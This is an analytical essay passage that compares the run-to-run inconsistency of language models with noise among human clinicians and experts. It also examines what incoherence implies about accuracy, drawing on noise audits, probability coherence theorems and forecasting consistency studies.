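Some of the differences had mechanical causes. The agents sometimes sent an order to the wrong address on the record server. When Bellibatlu and colleagues tried the same order at both addresses on a real server, the server created the order at one and rejected it at the other. The benchmark reports success for any order it can read, without carrying it out, so the agent could not detect the error. In three tasks, Qwen placed a referral in four runs but failed to place it in the fifth, because it wrote the request in a faulty format and repeated the fault on retrying. But neither cause explains why Llama recorded different codes, values, medications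 or doses in 28 tasks.

The study is of limited use to anyone choosing an accurate model, because both models it tested were small, compressed to run on a single consumer graphics card, and passed only 18% to 31% of their runs. Across all four columns, 38 tasks had orders that differed between runs and a verdict that didn't. The agent failed every run in 36 of them, and in the other two only the label on an identical procedure code varied. The study therefore shows that weak agents fail in different ways from run to run, and that a pass-or-fail score doesn't show this. It found no task in which an agent passed every run while changing what it ordered. Bellibatlu and colleagues say that a frontier model, one of the most capable available, might show none of this.

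Compression also changed which errors Qwen made. With a less compressed version, orders were still unstable on the same ten tasks, but the wrong addresses disappeared and missing orders became more common. A hospital should therefore test the exact version it will use, and compare what the agent did as well as whether it passed.

### Larger models

The six models that Landon and colleagues tested in spring 2025 were much more capable, but they also changed their answers. Besides the transfusion case, the researchers asked whether to restart a blood thinner after a bleeding ulcer, whether to discharge a patient whose kidney test had worsened slightly, and whether to give a substitute blood thinner around a procedure.

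Since each decision had two options, the models' consistency scores can be converted into pairwise disagreement, the share of pairs of answers that differ. A four-to-one split, for example, means 40% disagreement. Of the 24 combinations of model and case, 12 had at least one change of recommendation, but the average pairwise disagreement was 25%. It ranged from zero for OpenEvidence, a specialised medical model, to 55% for Grok 3. The majority recommendations of two different models differed 52% of the time, which is more than the models disagreed with themselves on average.

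These figures are rough because they come from only four cases, and Landon and colleagues chose cases on which doctors disagree. *Assessing the Limitations of Large Language Models* reports more consistent results from an earlier test on real patients with a narrowed heart valve. GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 recommended the same treatment for the same patient in all ten runs, while smaller models gave conflicting recommendations. All the models in that study also made some things up, so even the consistent recommendations weren't necessarily sound.

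In a much larger test, Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026) changed the form of each question instead of repeating it. For *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?*, they gave 8,742 medical questions from 15 datasets to 23 models. They changed the options' labels from letters to numbers, changed the options' order, or replaced the multiple-choice question with a yes-or-no question about each option. A reversal means that the model chose a different option after the change. Of the five models in the table, Jev is a commercial model that scores a list of possible decisions instead of writing text, D3 is an open alternative to Jev, and the other three are language models.

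| | Accuracy change, new order | Reversals, new order | Accuracy change, yes-or-no | Reversals, yes-or-no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3-27B | +0.3 points | 4.5% | −0.4 points | 7.3% |
| Jev-1.14 | 0.0 | 6.5% | +0.2 | 7.1% |
| Gemma4-31B-IT | −0.6 | 6.3% | −2.8 | 12.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −0.2 | 10.3% | −3.8 | 16.9% |
| Baichuan-M3-235B | +1.4 | 16.6% | −6.2 | 33.9% |

Qwen3.8-27B changed one decision in ten when the options were reordered, but its accuracy barely changed. It gained about as many correct answers as it lost, and some of the changes were probably from one wrong answer to another. Baichuan, a medical model, was the least consistent of the five models even though it was by far the largest.

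Du and colleagues made every model answer without writing out any reasoning first, and the five models in the table got only 56% to 67% of the original questions right. A model that reasons first might be more consistent. Instability is even less surprising in a model that is mostly guessing. D'Amario and colleagues slightly reworded their instructions for HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, the best of six small medical models. With either wording it got 35% of the five-option questions right, compared with 20% for guessing, but it chose the same answer only 64% of the time.

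None of these tests was also run on people. Landon and colleagues wrote in a summary for Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute, that six human clinicians would probably disagree on such cases too. That is plausible, but they didn't measure it.

### Noise audits

Other sources provide plenty of evidence that people are inconsistent. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein made much of it widely known with their book *Noise* (2021). By noise they mean unwanted variation in judgments that should be the same, whereas bias is an average error in one direction. Collins, an economist who reviewed the evidence on his blog, compares bias to a bathroom scale that always reads four kilograms too heavy, and noise to one that gives a different reading each time.

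An organisation can measure its noise with a noise audit, in which many of its staff judge the same realistic cases independently. Conversable Economist's *bias has been overestimated at the expense of noise* (2019) quotes a talk in which Kahneman described doing this at an insurance company. About 50 underwriters each set a price for the same routine cases. The measure was the difference between the prices of two underwriters picked at random, divided by the average of the two prices. If one asks for $8,000 and the other for $14,000, the $6,000 difference divided by the $11,000 average gives 55%. This is pairwise disagreement for amounts of money, and it doesn't grow with the number of underwriters.

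*How noisy is your company*, published in strategy+business, reports that when 828 senior executives were asked how much variation they expected in expert judgments, their median answer was 10%. The actual median was 55% for one group of staff and 43% for the staff who decided how much to pay on claims. If executives underestimate the variation among their own staff that badly, they are likely to judge a model's contradictions by a standard of consistency that their staff don't meet.

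Other well-known figures are harder to use. Econlib's review of the book cites a 1977 survey in which 47 judges recommended sentences ranging from 30 days to five years for the same burglary. That range doesn't measure how far apart two typical judges were, and it tends to widen as more judges join the survey, much as the chance of at least one flip rises with every run.

Medical panels have the same problem. Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues (2025), in *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma*, had eight expert pathologists, with a median of 34 years' experience, classify 792 suspicious skin lesions as invasive melanoma, early melanoma that hadn't yet spread into deeper skin, mole or something else. All eight agreed on only 53.5% of the lesions, and on 10 of the 73 early melanomas. A single dissenter is enough to break unanimity, but the published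 vote counts imply that two of the pathologists, picked at random, would still disagree on between 19% and 23% of the lesions, which is a lot for such experienced experts.

These studies compare different people, each of whom might be perfectly self-consistent. They still matter because the model would usually replace a whole staff. In an invented example, each doctor in a large department contradicts herself on 10% of cases when she sees them again, two different doctors disagree on 25%, and two runs of a model disagree on 15%. The model is less coherent than any one doctor, but for a patient who can't choose her doctor, it is more predictable than the department. Replacing many people with one model removes the differences between people and leaves only the differences between the model's runs. However, every patient is then exposed to the model's stable mistakes, and only a test of accuracy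 can show how many there are.

*FinResearchBench II* (2026) compared three financial analysts, each with about ten years' experience, with three leading language models. They all applied the same marking criteria to 4,052 items from financial reports. Two analysts agreed 81% of the time, and an analyst and a model agreed 85% of the time, so replacing an analyst with a model would not have made the marking on this task less uniform. The figures don't show how often an analyst or a model would have given the same item the same mark twice.

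### The same person twice

The closest human equivalent of rerunning a model is to give someone the same case again after enough time to forget it. Researchers call the variation between that person's answers "occasion noise" and attribute it to passing influences such as tiredness, hunger and workload. It has had little attention in medicine. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 14 studies of noise in doctors' decisions and classed only three as showing occasion noise.

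Pathology has some of the best data on human consistency, because a slide stays the same between readings. Medicine Matters describes a study in which 118 pathologists looked at the same set of 48 skin biopsies twice, at least eight months apart. They repeated their own diagnosis for 77% of the harmless moles and 83% of the thicker invasive melanomas, but for only 35% of the cases with moderately abnormal cells, 60% of those with severely abnormal cells or the earliest melanoma, and 63% of the thin invasive melanomas. Breast biopsies show a similar pattern. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites self-agreement of 92% for invasive cancer, 84% for an early cancer confined to the milk ducts and 53% for benign tissue with abnormal cells.

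Self-agreement is low outside medicine too. Collins cites a study in which programmers' estimates for the same project differed by a median of 71%.

Dlugos and colleagues describe a survey by Rutkow and colleagues that asked surgeons for treatment decisions on the same cases on two occasions. In 12 of the 19 test cases, at least 20% of the surgeons reversed their opinion, and in one case more than 40% did. The typical case had a reversal rate of 20% to 29%. This is a pairwise rate, and it is close to the 25% average for the six models in Landon and colleagues' test. The comparison is only suggestive, because the cases were different and both groups of researchers included difficult ones. But the survey does suggest that surgeons, like the models, sometimes change their advice on hard cases.

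When people are retested, they may recognise a case and repeat what they said before, which makes them look more consistent than they are. Retesting a model in a fresh session, with its memory features switched off, avoids this problem. Waiting several months before retesting people reduces it, but over a long enough gap a doctor may also change her mind for good reasons, such as a new guideline.

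### Experts and models on the same cases

The most direct comparison so far comes from disability assessment. In *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency*, Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues (2026) wrote fictional descriptions of people with autism, ADHD or dyslexia. Eighteen physicians, 17 psychologists and seven language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, rated how well each person functioned on a five-point scale and then decided whether the person needed constant or long-term care. In Poland, assessment boards make this decision, which can determine whether a parent can afford to give up work.

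Wodziński and colleagues found no significant relationship between the ratings and the decisions among either the experts or the models, though one would expect people with lower ratings to get care more often. They conclude that both groups are inconsistent.

That conclusion is probably too strong. The analysis appears to relate each assessor's ratings to the number of times that assessor granted care. If so, it tests whether harsher raters grant care more often, not whether an assessor grants care to the people she rated lowest. Even if each assessor followed the expected order perfectly, there might be no relationship across assessors. The samples were also small, so the analysis could easily have missed a modest relationship.

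The rule is also open to dispute. The regulations tie care to "basic life needs". Most physicians took this to mean eating, dressing and moving about, while most psychologists also included communication and relationships. The two professions rated functioning about equally, but psychologists granted care in 5.4 of ten cases on average and physicians in 3.7. The models granted it in 3.6 and mostly defined basic needs as the physicians did. An assessor with a narrow definition can rate someone's functioning as poor and refuse care without contradicting herself. The study shows more convincingly that an applicant's chances depend on who assesses her, and that these models would tend to decide as the physicians did.

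The same study also contains a cleaner consistency check, in which the researchers changed the order of the information in some descriptions and the photograph attached to others. Neither change had a significant effect on the experts' decisions or the models'. However, each expert saw only one version of each case, so the test could detect a shift in the experts' average but not an individual who would have contradicted herself.

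A hospital that wants a usable baseline would have to improve on this design. Its own clinicians and the model should judge the same matched cases, and each clinician should see both versions of a case, months apart and mixed in with other cases. *Measuring clinical uncertainty and equipoise by applying the agreement study methodology*, a guide to agreement studies, recommends recruiting many clinicians from every specialty involved and says that they needn't be a representative sample. That works for measuring how uncertain a treatment decision is, but a baseline needs a representative sample because it is meant to estimate what would happen to patients if these particular people kept making the decision.

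The test also has to be fairly large. If n cases each produce one pair of answers and a share d of the pairs disagree, the standard error of d is about √(d(1 − d)/n). Suppose that, with 300 cases, 15% of the model's pairs disagree and 20% of the clinicians' pairs do. If the two estimates are independent, the standard error of the five-point difference is about three points, so chance could explain it. Running the model more times per case costs little and sharpens its estimate somewhat, but it doesn't sharpen the clinicians' estimate, and their second readings are the main expense.

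Finally, the comparison should separate clear cases from borderline ones, because people are inconsistent mostly on the borderline ones. Rutkow and colleagues included nine control cases alongside their 19 test cases, and on eight of the nine, more than 95% of the surgeons agreed. The model's incoherence shouldn't count against it if it gives inconsistent answers about the same patients as the doctors do. But if it does so for patients about whom every doctor would give the same answer twice, it has a fault that the doctors don't have, even if it is inconsistent less often overall.

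## What incoherence proves about accuracy

A model that contradicts itself must be making mistakes, and the rate of contradictions sets a minimum for its error rate. But the minimum is low enough that a model can contradict itself fairly often and still make far fewer mistakes than the people it would replace.

### The half-disagreement bound

Suppose a model answers yes or no to two equivalent descriptions of each patient. If the two answers differ, exactly one is wrong, because the right answer is the same for both. If they match, both are right or both are wrong. Let d be the share of pairs in which the answers differ, and b the share in which both are wrong. The first kind of pair contains one error and the second contains two, so the average pair contains d + 2b errors. Each pair has two answers, so the error rate is e = d/2 + b.

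Because b can't be negative, the error rate is at least half the pairwise disagreement. *Second Order PAC-Bayesian Bounds for the Weighted Majority Vote* (2020), a paper on combining the votes of many classifiers, gives the same equation, rearranged.

A model that is 95% accurate has an error rate of 5%, so it can disagree with itself on up to 10% of pairs. On the pairs where it disagrees with itself it is right exactly half the time, however accurate it is elsewhere. If a hospital has measured both the accuracy and the disagreement, it can also work out how many errors a consistency check would miss:

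| Disagreement of a 95% accurate model | Pairs with both answers wrong | Error rate when the answers match |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 5% |
| 4% | 3% | 3.1% |
| 8% | 1% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 0% | 0% |

So if two models are equally accurate, the one that contradicts itself more makes fewer errors when its answers match.

The bound seldom shows whether a model is less accurate than people. If doctors misjudge 10% of patients, a model's contradictions alone would prove it less accurate only if it contradicted itself on more than 20% of pairs. The bound also applies to doctors. In the typical case in Rutkow and colleagues' survey, 20% to 29% of surgeons reversed their advice. If the case had a single right answer, at least 10% to 14.5% of their answers were wrong.

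With more than two runs, the tester can get a higher minimum error rate by counting the less common answers. In the transfusion case, a model that split three to two had a pairwise disagreement of 60%, which implies an error rate of at least 30%. But at least two of the five answers were wrong, whichever answer was right, so the true minimum is 40%.

All this assumes that each case has one right answer, which may not be true of the transfusion case. Lawyers face the same difficulty when judges decide similar cases differently. In *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication*, Fischman distinguishes between inconsistency among judges, indeterminacy in the law and judicial error, and argues that data on decisions can support only limited conclusions about them.

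With more than two possible answers, the minimum still holds, but two differing answers can both be wrong, so the model may be right less than half the time when it contradicts itself. The same is true when a model breaks an ordering rule. If it sends the milder case to hospital and the more serious one home, both decisions may be wrong.

### What disagreement implies about untested wordings

How often a model's answers change between two ways of describing the same cases also limits how much its accuracy can differ between them. Suppose a model is right about 92% of patients when a nurse writes the description, and its yes-or-no answer changes for 10% of patients when they write their own. At worst, every change turned a right answer into a wrong one, and the model is 82% accurate on the patients' descriptions. At best, the model corrected its errors on the 8% of patients it had gotten wrong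 and made new errors on another 2%, so it is 98% accurate.

If the staff are 90% accurate on patients' messages, the model could be better or worse than they are. A hospital that had tested the model only on nurses' descriptions would then need a second accuracy test before relying on the model to be more accurate than staff. If the disagreement had been 1%, the model would have been at least 91% accurate on patients' messages, and the hospital would not have needed a second test. So a consistency check can show whether an accuracy result is likely to hold when the input changes.

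### The dominance theorem

Many models give probabilities instead of decisions, such as a 30% chance that a patient will need intensive care. A set of probabilities is incoherent if, for example, the probabilities of an event and its opposite don't add up to 1. For any incoherent set, some coherent set will score better on accuracy whatever happens, and a forecaster can find it without knowing the outcome.

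This result is called the dominance theorem. Bruno de Finetti worked out the idea for squared error in the 1970s, and in 1998 the philosopher James Joyce used a similar result to argue that rational beliefs must be coherent. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) proves the theorem for a broad class of scoring rules. It also proves the converse, that no other forecast does at least as well as a coherent one in every possible outcome.

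Suppose a model gives event A a probability of 0.5 and not-A a probability of 0.7. If A happens, the total squared error is (1 − 0.5)² + (0 − 0.7)² = 0.74. If it doesn't, the total is (0 − 0.5)² + (1 − 0.7)² = 0.34. The probabilities add up to 1.2, which is 0.2 more than they should. Subtracting 0.1 from each gives 0.4 and 0.6, which reduces the total error by 0.02 in both cases, to 0.72 if A happens and 0.32 if it doesn't.

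We can see why this works by plotting each forecast as a point, with the probability of A on one axis and the probability of not-A on the other. The coherent forecasts form a straight line from (1, 0), which is the truth if A happens, to (0, 1), which is the truth if it doesn't. A forecast's total squared error is its squared distance from whichever end turns out to be true. The correction moves the forecast onto the line at a right angle, so by Pythagoras's theorem its squared distance to either end falls by the squared length of the move, which is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02.

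In general, an excess of s costs s²/2, so a small incoherence costs very little. Probabilities that add up to 1.02 lose only 0.0002.

The same approach works for other rules of probability. In Predd and colleagues' example, event E can't happen without event F, just as a team can't win the World Cup without getting through the group stage. A forecast of 0.95 for E and 0.55 for F is incoherent. A forecast of 0.6 for E and 0.9 for F has a lower total squared error in all three possible outcomes: 0.17 against 0.205 if both events happen, 0.37 against 1.105 if only F does, and 1.17 against 1.205 if neither does.

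The theorem requires a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Squared error is proper. Someone who believes that an event has a 0.6 chance expects a penalty of 0.24 if she reports 0.6, and 0.2425 if she reports 0.65. If the penalty is instead the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, reporting 0.65 lowers her expected penalty from 0.48 to 0.47, so she does better by exaggerating.

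The guarantee can disappear under such a rule. If error is the sum of the plain gaps between forecasts and outcomes, the incoherent 0.5 and 0.7 score 1.2 if A happens and 0.8 if it doesn't, and so do the corrected 0.4 and 0.6. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) examines exactly what a scoring rule needs for the theorem to hold.

Making a model's yes-or-no decisions consistent is not guaranteed to make them more accurate. If a model answers yes to one wording of a question and no to an equivalent wording, it gets exactly one right. If it had to give the same answer to both, it would get both right or both wrong, so its accuracy could rise or fall.

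### Why a provable improvement is no reason to switch

The theorem compares an incoherent forecast with a corrected version of the same forecast. It doesn't show that coherent forecasters in general do better. Suppose that A happens 30% of the time:

| Probabilities of A and not-A | Error if A happens | Error if it doesn't | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
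| 0.5 and 0.7 (incoherent) | 0.74 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The incoherent forecaster's average score is 0.46, and that of the coherent forecaster who says 0.6 and 0.4 is 0.60. The best possible average for anyone who gives the same forecast every time is 0.42. The incoherent forecaster's average is 0.04 above that, half because the probabilities don't add up to 1 and half because they would still be slightly off if corrected to do so. The coherent forecaster's average is 0.18 above the best possible, entirely because A is much less likely than she thinks.

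If A happened more than 47.5% of the time, the coherent forecaster would do better. So which forecaster is more accurate depends on how often A happens, and we can't infer that from whether their forecasts are coherent.

When a hospital is choosing between an incoherent model and its staff, the theorem proves that a corrected version of the model would be more accurate than the model, but it doesn't prove that the staff would be. A car with underinflated tyres would use less fuel if someone pumped them up, but that is no reason to swap it for a car that uses more. If the staff's probabilities are incoherent too, the theorem proves that those probabilities could also be more accurate.

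The hospital should make a correction when it is easy. But correcting a probability requires the related ones, and in ordinary use someone asks for the chance that a patient will need intensive care and never asks for the chance that she won't. Checking every judgment against all the others quickly becomes impractical. Even comparing 1,000 judgments two at a time takes 499,500 comparisons, and some contradictions appear only among three or more judgments.

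### Whether incoherence costs anything in practice

Many psychologists and economists have assumed that incoherence is costly, partly because of the money pump argument. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If she owns A, she will pay a little to swap it for C, a little more to swap C for B, and more again to swap B for A. She then owns A again but has less money, and a trader could repeat this indefinitely.

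Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016), in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, looked for evidence that people are continually exploited because their choices are incoherent. They found 107 articles on the subject, but none documented a case. They also searched for studies of preference reversals, in which people choose one lottery over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected. Of the 1,036 articles they found, only four tested whether the reversals cost people anything.

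In those four studies, experimenters traded against the participants, and the reversals or their cost fell substantially. In one, the reversal rate began at 33%, halved after three rounds and was below 5% after nine. Arkes and colleagues then asked about 1,000 researchers for examples of incoherence making people poorer, sicker or less accurate. Only one of the ten studies the researchers suggested seemed worth a closer look, and its bets were hypothetical.

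Arkes and colleagues acknowledge that a lack of evidence that incoherence does harm doesn't show that it is harmless. Few researchers had looked, and those who found nothing may have had trouble publishing. The evidence is also less reassuring about models than about people, because the participants learned from their losses, while a deployed model usually stays the same until its developer changes it. It could lose to the same trick every time.

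Arkes and colleagues also argue that sensible behaviour can break a rule of coherence. In their example, adapted from the economist Amartya Sen, a polite guest declines an apple when it is the last one in the basket but takes one when there are two. Adding an option has reversed his choice, which breaks a standard rule of consistent choice. But both choices follow the same sensible policy of not taking the last apple. This defence doesn't work for a model whose triage advice changes with the patient's tone.

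A stronger argument for putting accuracy ahead of coherence is that incoherent beliefs can be more accurate than coherent ones. Someone who is 99% sure that HIV doesn't cause AIDS and gives a 1% chance that it does is coherent. Someone who is 99.9% sure that HIV causes AIDS and gives a 1% chance that it doesn't is incoherent, because the probabilities add up to more than 100%, but is much closer to the truth. A belief similar to the first person's in the South African government delayed treatment and led to an estimated 330,000 deaths.

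### Whether coherent people are more accurate

Even if incoherence does little harm in itself, it could be a sign of poor judgment. In *Consistent Bayesians Are No More Accurate Than Non-Bayesians*, Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) tested this by asking men at a large economics conference about a blood test for prostate cancer.

The interviewer told the men that 5% of symptomless American men in their 50s test positive and that 2.5% have the cancer. He then asked for the chance that a man who tests positive has the cancer, and the chance that a man with the cancer tests positive. By Bayes' rule, the first answer must be half the second, whatever else a person believes, because 2.5% is half of 5%. The researchers measured accuracy with different questions. They asked for a man's lifetime chances of getting the disease and of dying from it, and compared the answers with published estimates.

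Among the 125 men with usable answers, inconsistency and inaccuracy had practically no correlation (−0.042). The 24 men whose answers fitted Bayes' rule exactly were, if anything, less accurate than the rest. Their average inaccuracy was 1.26 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.90 for the others.

In *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments*, Zhu, Newall and colleagues (2022) found the opposite with an easier subject. They asked 45 poker novices, 37 amateurs and 186 experts how often various combinations would turn up if someone dealt three cards 1,000 times. The questions came in sets of three that covered every possibility, so the answers to each set should have added up to 1,000. The participants also answered the same questions about coloured balls drawn from an urn.

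The researchers compared each person's coherence on one set with their accuracy on another. Using the same answers for both could have produced a link automatically, since perfectly accurate answers are always coherent. They calculated 30 correlations in each group. Greater coherence went with significantly greater accuracy in 25 of the correlations for novices, 16 for amateurs and 27 for experts, and never with significantly lower accuracy.

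To explain this, Zhu and colleagues propose that people estimate a probability by imagining a few cases and counting how many fit. If M of N imagined cases fit, the estimate is (M + 1)/(N + 2), which pulls estimates from small samples towards one half. Someone who imagines a single case can only answer 1/3 or 2/3, so her estimates for three mutually exclusive outcomes add up to anything from 1 to 2. If she imagines ten cases for each outcome, her estimates will usually be closer to the truth and their total closer to 1. On this account, people who imagine more cases are more coherent and more accurate, even though neither quality causes the other.

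When Zhu and colleagues simulated Berg and colleagues' survey with this model, the underlying correlation between coherence and accuracy was only 0.086, and a survey of that size had a 21% chance of detecting it. Berg and colleagues had defended their sample by calculating a 96.7% chance of detecting a correlation of one third. Both calculations can be right, because stronger correlations are easier to detect. The survey is good evidence against a strong correlation on those questions but provides little evidence about a weak one.

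The two studies are compatible if incoherence reveals only some kinds of error. In Zhu and colleagues' model, people differ in how noisy their estimates are, and noise makes answers both inaccurate and incoherent. A person with a settled false belief can be inaccurate without being incoherent, like the older ChatGPT model that kept repeating its mistakes. A low rate of incoherence is therefore encouraging only if there is another reason to think the decision-maker has few stable mistakes.

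Coherence can still be useful when nobody knows the right answers yet. Collins, Mandel and colleagues report in *The Wisdom of the Coherent* that earlier researchers had improved group forecasts by giving more weight to people whose probabilities were more coherent. But those findings are about people, and the correlation between coherence and accuracy needs to be measured separately in AI systems.

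### Whether more coherence is always better

Philosophers disagree about whether a decision-maker who can't be fully coherent should try to be as coherent as possible. Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel argue that getting closer to coherence is an improvement in itself. They proved that moving an incoherent forecast in a straight line towards the nearest coherent one makes it more accurate whatever happens. For example, suppose a forecast gives A a probability of 0.5 and not-A a probability of 0.7. The nearest coherent forecast is 0.4 and 0.6. Moving halfway there gives 0.45 and 0.65, which has a Brier score of 0.725 if A happens and 0.325 if it doesn't. Both scores are better than the original forecast's and worse than the fully corrected one's.

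The result covers only forecasts on that path, so it doesn't show that the less incoherent of two forecasters is more accurate. The forecaster who says 0.6 and 0.4 is a counterexample.

Babic objects in *Approximate Coherentism and Luck* that luck can decide which of two people is less incoherent. In his example, two people, here called Ann and Ben, have beliefs about a coin whose chance of landing tails, θ, is unknown. A coherent belief spreads a total weight of 1 over the possible values of θ. Ann gives each value a weight of 1/(1 − θ), for an infinite total. Ben gives each value a weight of 1/√(θ(1 − θ)), for a total of about 3.14, so he is closer to coherence.

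They toss the coin once and apply Bayes' rule, multiplying each weight by the chance of the result they saw. Ben's total is about 1.57 whichever way the coin lands. If it lands heads, Ann's weights all become 1 and so does her total, which makes her perfectly coherent. If it lands tails, her total is still infinite. Both responded properly to the evidence, and the result of one toss determined which of them ended up more coherent.

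The objection depends on leaving out a step that people normally take when they use Bayes' rule, which is to rescale their weights so that they add up to 1. Rescaling would make Ben coherent in both cases. Babic leaves it out because it would remove the incoherence that De Bona and Staffel want to measure. His example also needs a belief with an infinite total, which can't arise from a finite list of percentages, and he grants that the reversal becomes less likely with more tosses. The objection is therefore a minor worry for a hospital that compares a model with its staff on hundreds of cases.

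The philosopher David Thorstad makes an objection that matters more for AI. Thorstad, in *Accuracy and Coherence*, argues that the methods that produce the best decisions are often not the most coherent ones. His example is a buyer choosing between three automatic cars:

| | Car A | Car B | Car C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $19,000 | $18,600 | $17,800 |
| Safety rating | 4 stars | 2.5 stars | 1 star |

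Given three cars, A, B and C, a buyer who always picks the cheapest is coherent but buys C, which has a one-star safety rating. A more sensible buyer ignores price differences under $1,000 and then compares safety, where she ignores differences of one star or less. She prefers A to B and B to C, because in each pair the prices are close and the first car is more than one star safer. But C is $1,200 cheaper than A, so she prefers C to A, and her preferences form a cycle. Her method is usually better because it takes safety into account, but it is incoherent because it does so only when prices are close.

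*The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition*, the full version of his argument, addresses the apparent conflict with the dominance theorem. For any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set would be more accurate. But to produce coherent probabilities, a person might have to use a simpler method that makes larger errors. This tradeoff is consistent with the theorem, which is about finished judgments rather than ways of reaching them.

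Thorstad supports his claim mainly with constructed examples. He says the trade-off is common but not universal, and he doesn't measure how large it is. It could plausibly arise in a language model. A model that reads everything a patient writes can pick up an important detail that a five-question checklist would miss, but it can also react to her tone, which the checklist doesn't record. Hiding her message from the model to make it more coherent might reduce its accuracy more than the contradictions did. A hospital can test whether a particular change has this effect by measuring accuracy before and after.

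### Opponents who look for contradictions

So far, incoherence has mattered only through the errors it involves, but it matters more when somebody can gain from finding it. Suppose a bookmaker gives A a 0.5 probability of happening and a 0.7 probability of not happening, and prices bets accordingly. The bookmaker would pay 50p for a ticket worth £1 if A happens, and 70p for a ticket worth £1 if it doesn't. Anyone could sell the bookmaker both tickets for £1.20, pay out £1 whatever happened, and keep 20p. Zhu and colleagues' measure of incoherence can also be interpreted as the most that a gambler could be certain to lose on each pound bet.

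An accuracy test on ordinary cases can miss this kind of weakness. If a model makes a serious mistake on one input in 10,000, a test on 1,000 random cases will probably miss it, and so will most users. But an opponent who finds that input can use it every time. Fluri and colleagues showed with the chess program Leela that guided searches find such inputs more often than random searches do. A chess player can try to steer the game towards those positions.

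Outside games, the opponent might be a claimant who can reword a claim or send it again. Suppose an insurer's model rejects a false claim 90% of the time, and each attempt is independent. A claimant who needs only one approval has a 10% chance of success with one attempt, 65% with ten (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and 88% with twenty.

When someone can keep trying until he gets the answer he wants, his chance of succeeding at least once matters more than how often any two answers disagree. A model that made the same number of errors but always rejected the same claims would be much safer here, because trying again wouldn't change the answer.

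The danger depends on who supplies the input and what they want. A patient with chest pain has no reason to search for a wording that gets her sent home, so accuracy on ordinary messages is a fair guide to how well the model will do. Someone who wants an opioid prescription, a sick note or an insurance payment may well search for a wording that gets it. For those requests, the insurer or hospital should have testers reword and resubmit them to try to get the wrong decision, and should count how often the testers succeed within the number of attempts a real applicant would have.

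The organization should give its staff the same test as the model, because people can be exploited too. A patient can keep visiting doctors until one prescribes what he wants, and the underwriters Kahneman studied quoted such different prices that a customer who could choose between them would have saved a lot of money. If the model is easier to exploit than the staff, that could outweigh its greater accuracy on ordinary cases.

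## Whether incoherence shows which decisions are wrong

A hospital could have a doctor review the cases in which an incoherent model contradicts itself. This helps only if the model is wrong more often in those cases than in others. Evidence that more coherent models tend to be more accurate might help a hospital choose between two models, but it wouldn't help a doctor decide which of the chosen model's decisions to check.

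### Coherent models and accurate models

The most detailed evidence of a link across models comes from forecasting. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) asked eight language models for the probabilities of real events, using questions from prediction markets and others written from news articles. The outcomes were known by September 2024, so the researchers could calculate Brier scores. They also asked sets of related questions and tested whether the answers followed ten rules of probability.

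They put violations of different rules on one scale by calculating how much a bettor could be certain to win from a market maker who used the model's probabilities as prices. If a model gives an event 50% and its opposite 60%, the certain profit is about one cent, and the researchers counted any profit at least that large as a failure. The measure is stricter for probabilities near 0% or 100%. If the model gives 89% and 1%, the total is also ten points away from 100%, but the researchers' formula gives a profit of nearly six cents.

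The table shows how strongly the forecasters' average violation of each rule correlated with their Brier scores. Lower is better on both, so a positive correlation means that more coherent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

| Rule | Market questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| A and not-A add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Two wordings of a question get the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
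| If A implies B, B is at least as likely as A | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| P(A and B) is within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| P(A or B) is within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same rule for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
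| P(A) is the weighted average of P(A if B) and P(A if not B) | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The two multiplication rules for conditional probabilities correlated best with forecast quality, perhaps because a model can't satisfy them by giving noncommittal answers. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question satisfies the first two rules perfectly but fails the multiplication rule, because 50% of 50% is 25%. With so few models, the first rule's correlation of −0.36 could easily be chance, so it doesn't show that more coherent models make worse forecasts.

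Paleka and colleagues attribute part of the link between coherence and accuracy to better models being better at both. The models' error rates on a general knowledge exam also correlated with their Brier scores, at 0.55 for market questions and 0.38 for news questions, only a little weaker than the correlations for all ten rules together. If general ability produces both, making a model more coherent might not improve its forecasts, and it didn't reliably do so when the researchers tried.

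Their results also suggest that failed checks may be too common to help a reviewer choose which forecasts to examine. OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed the first rule on 58% of the market questions and the second on 56%. A reviewer who examined every failure would have to examine more than half of the forecasts.

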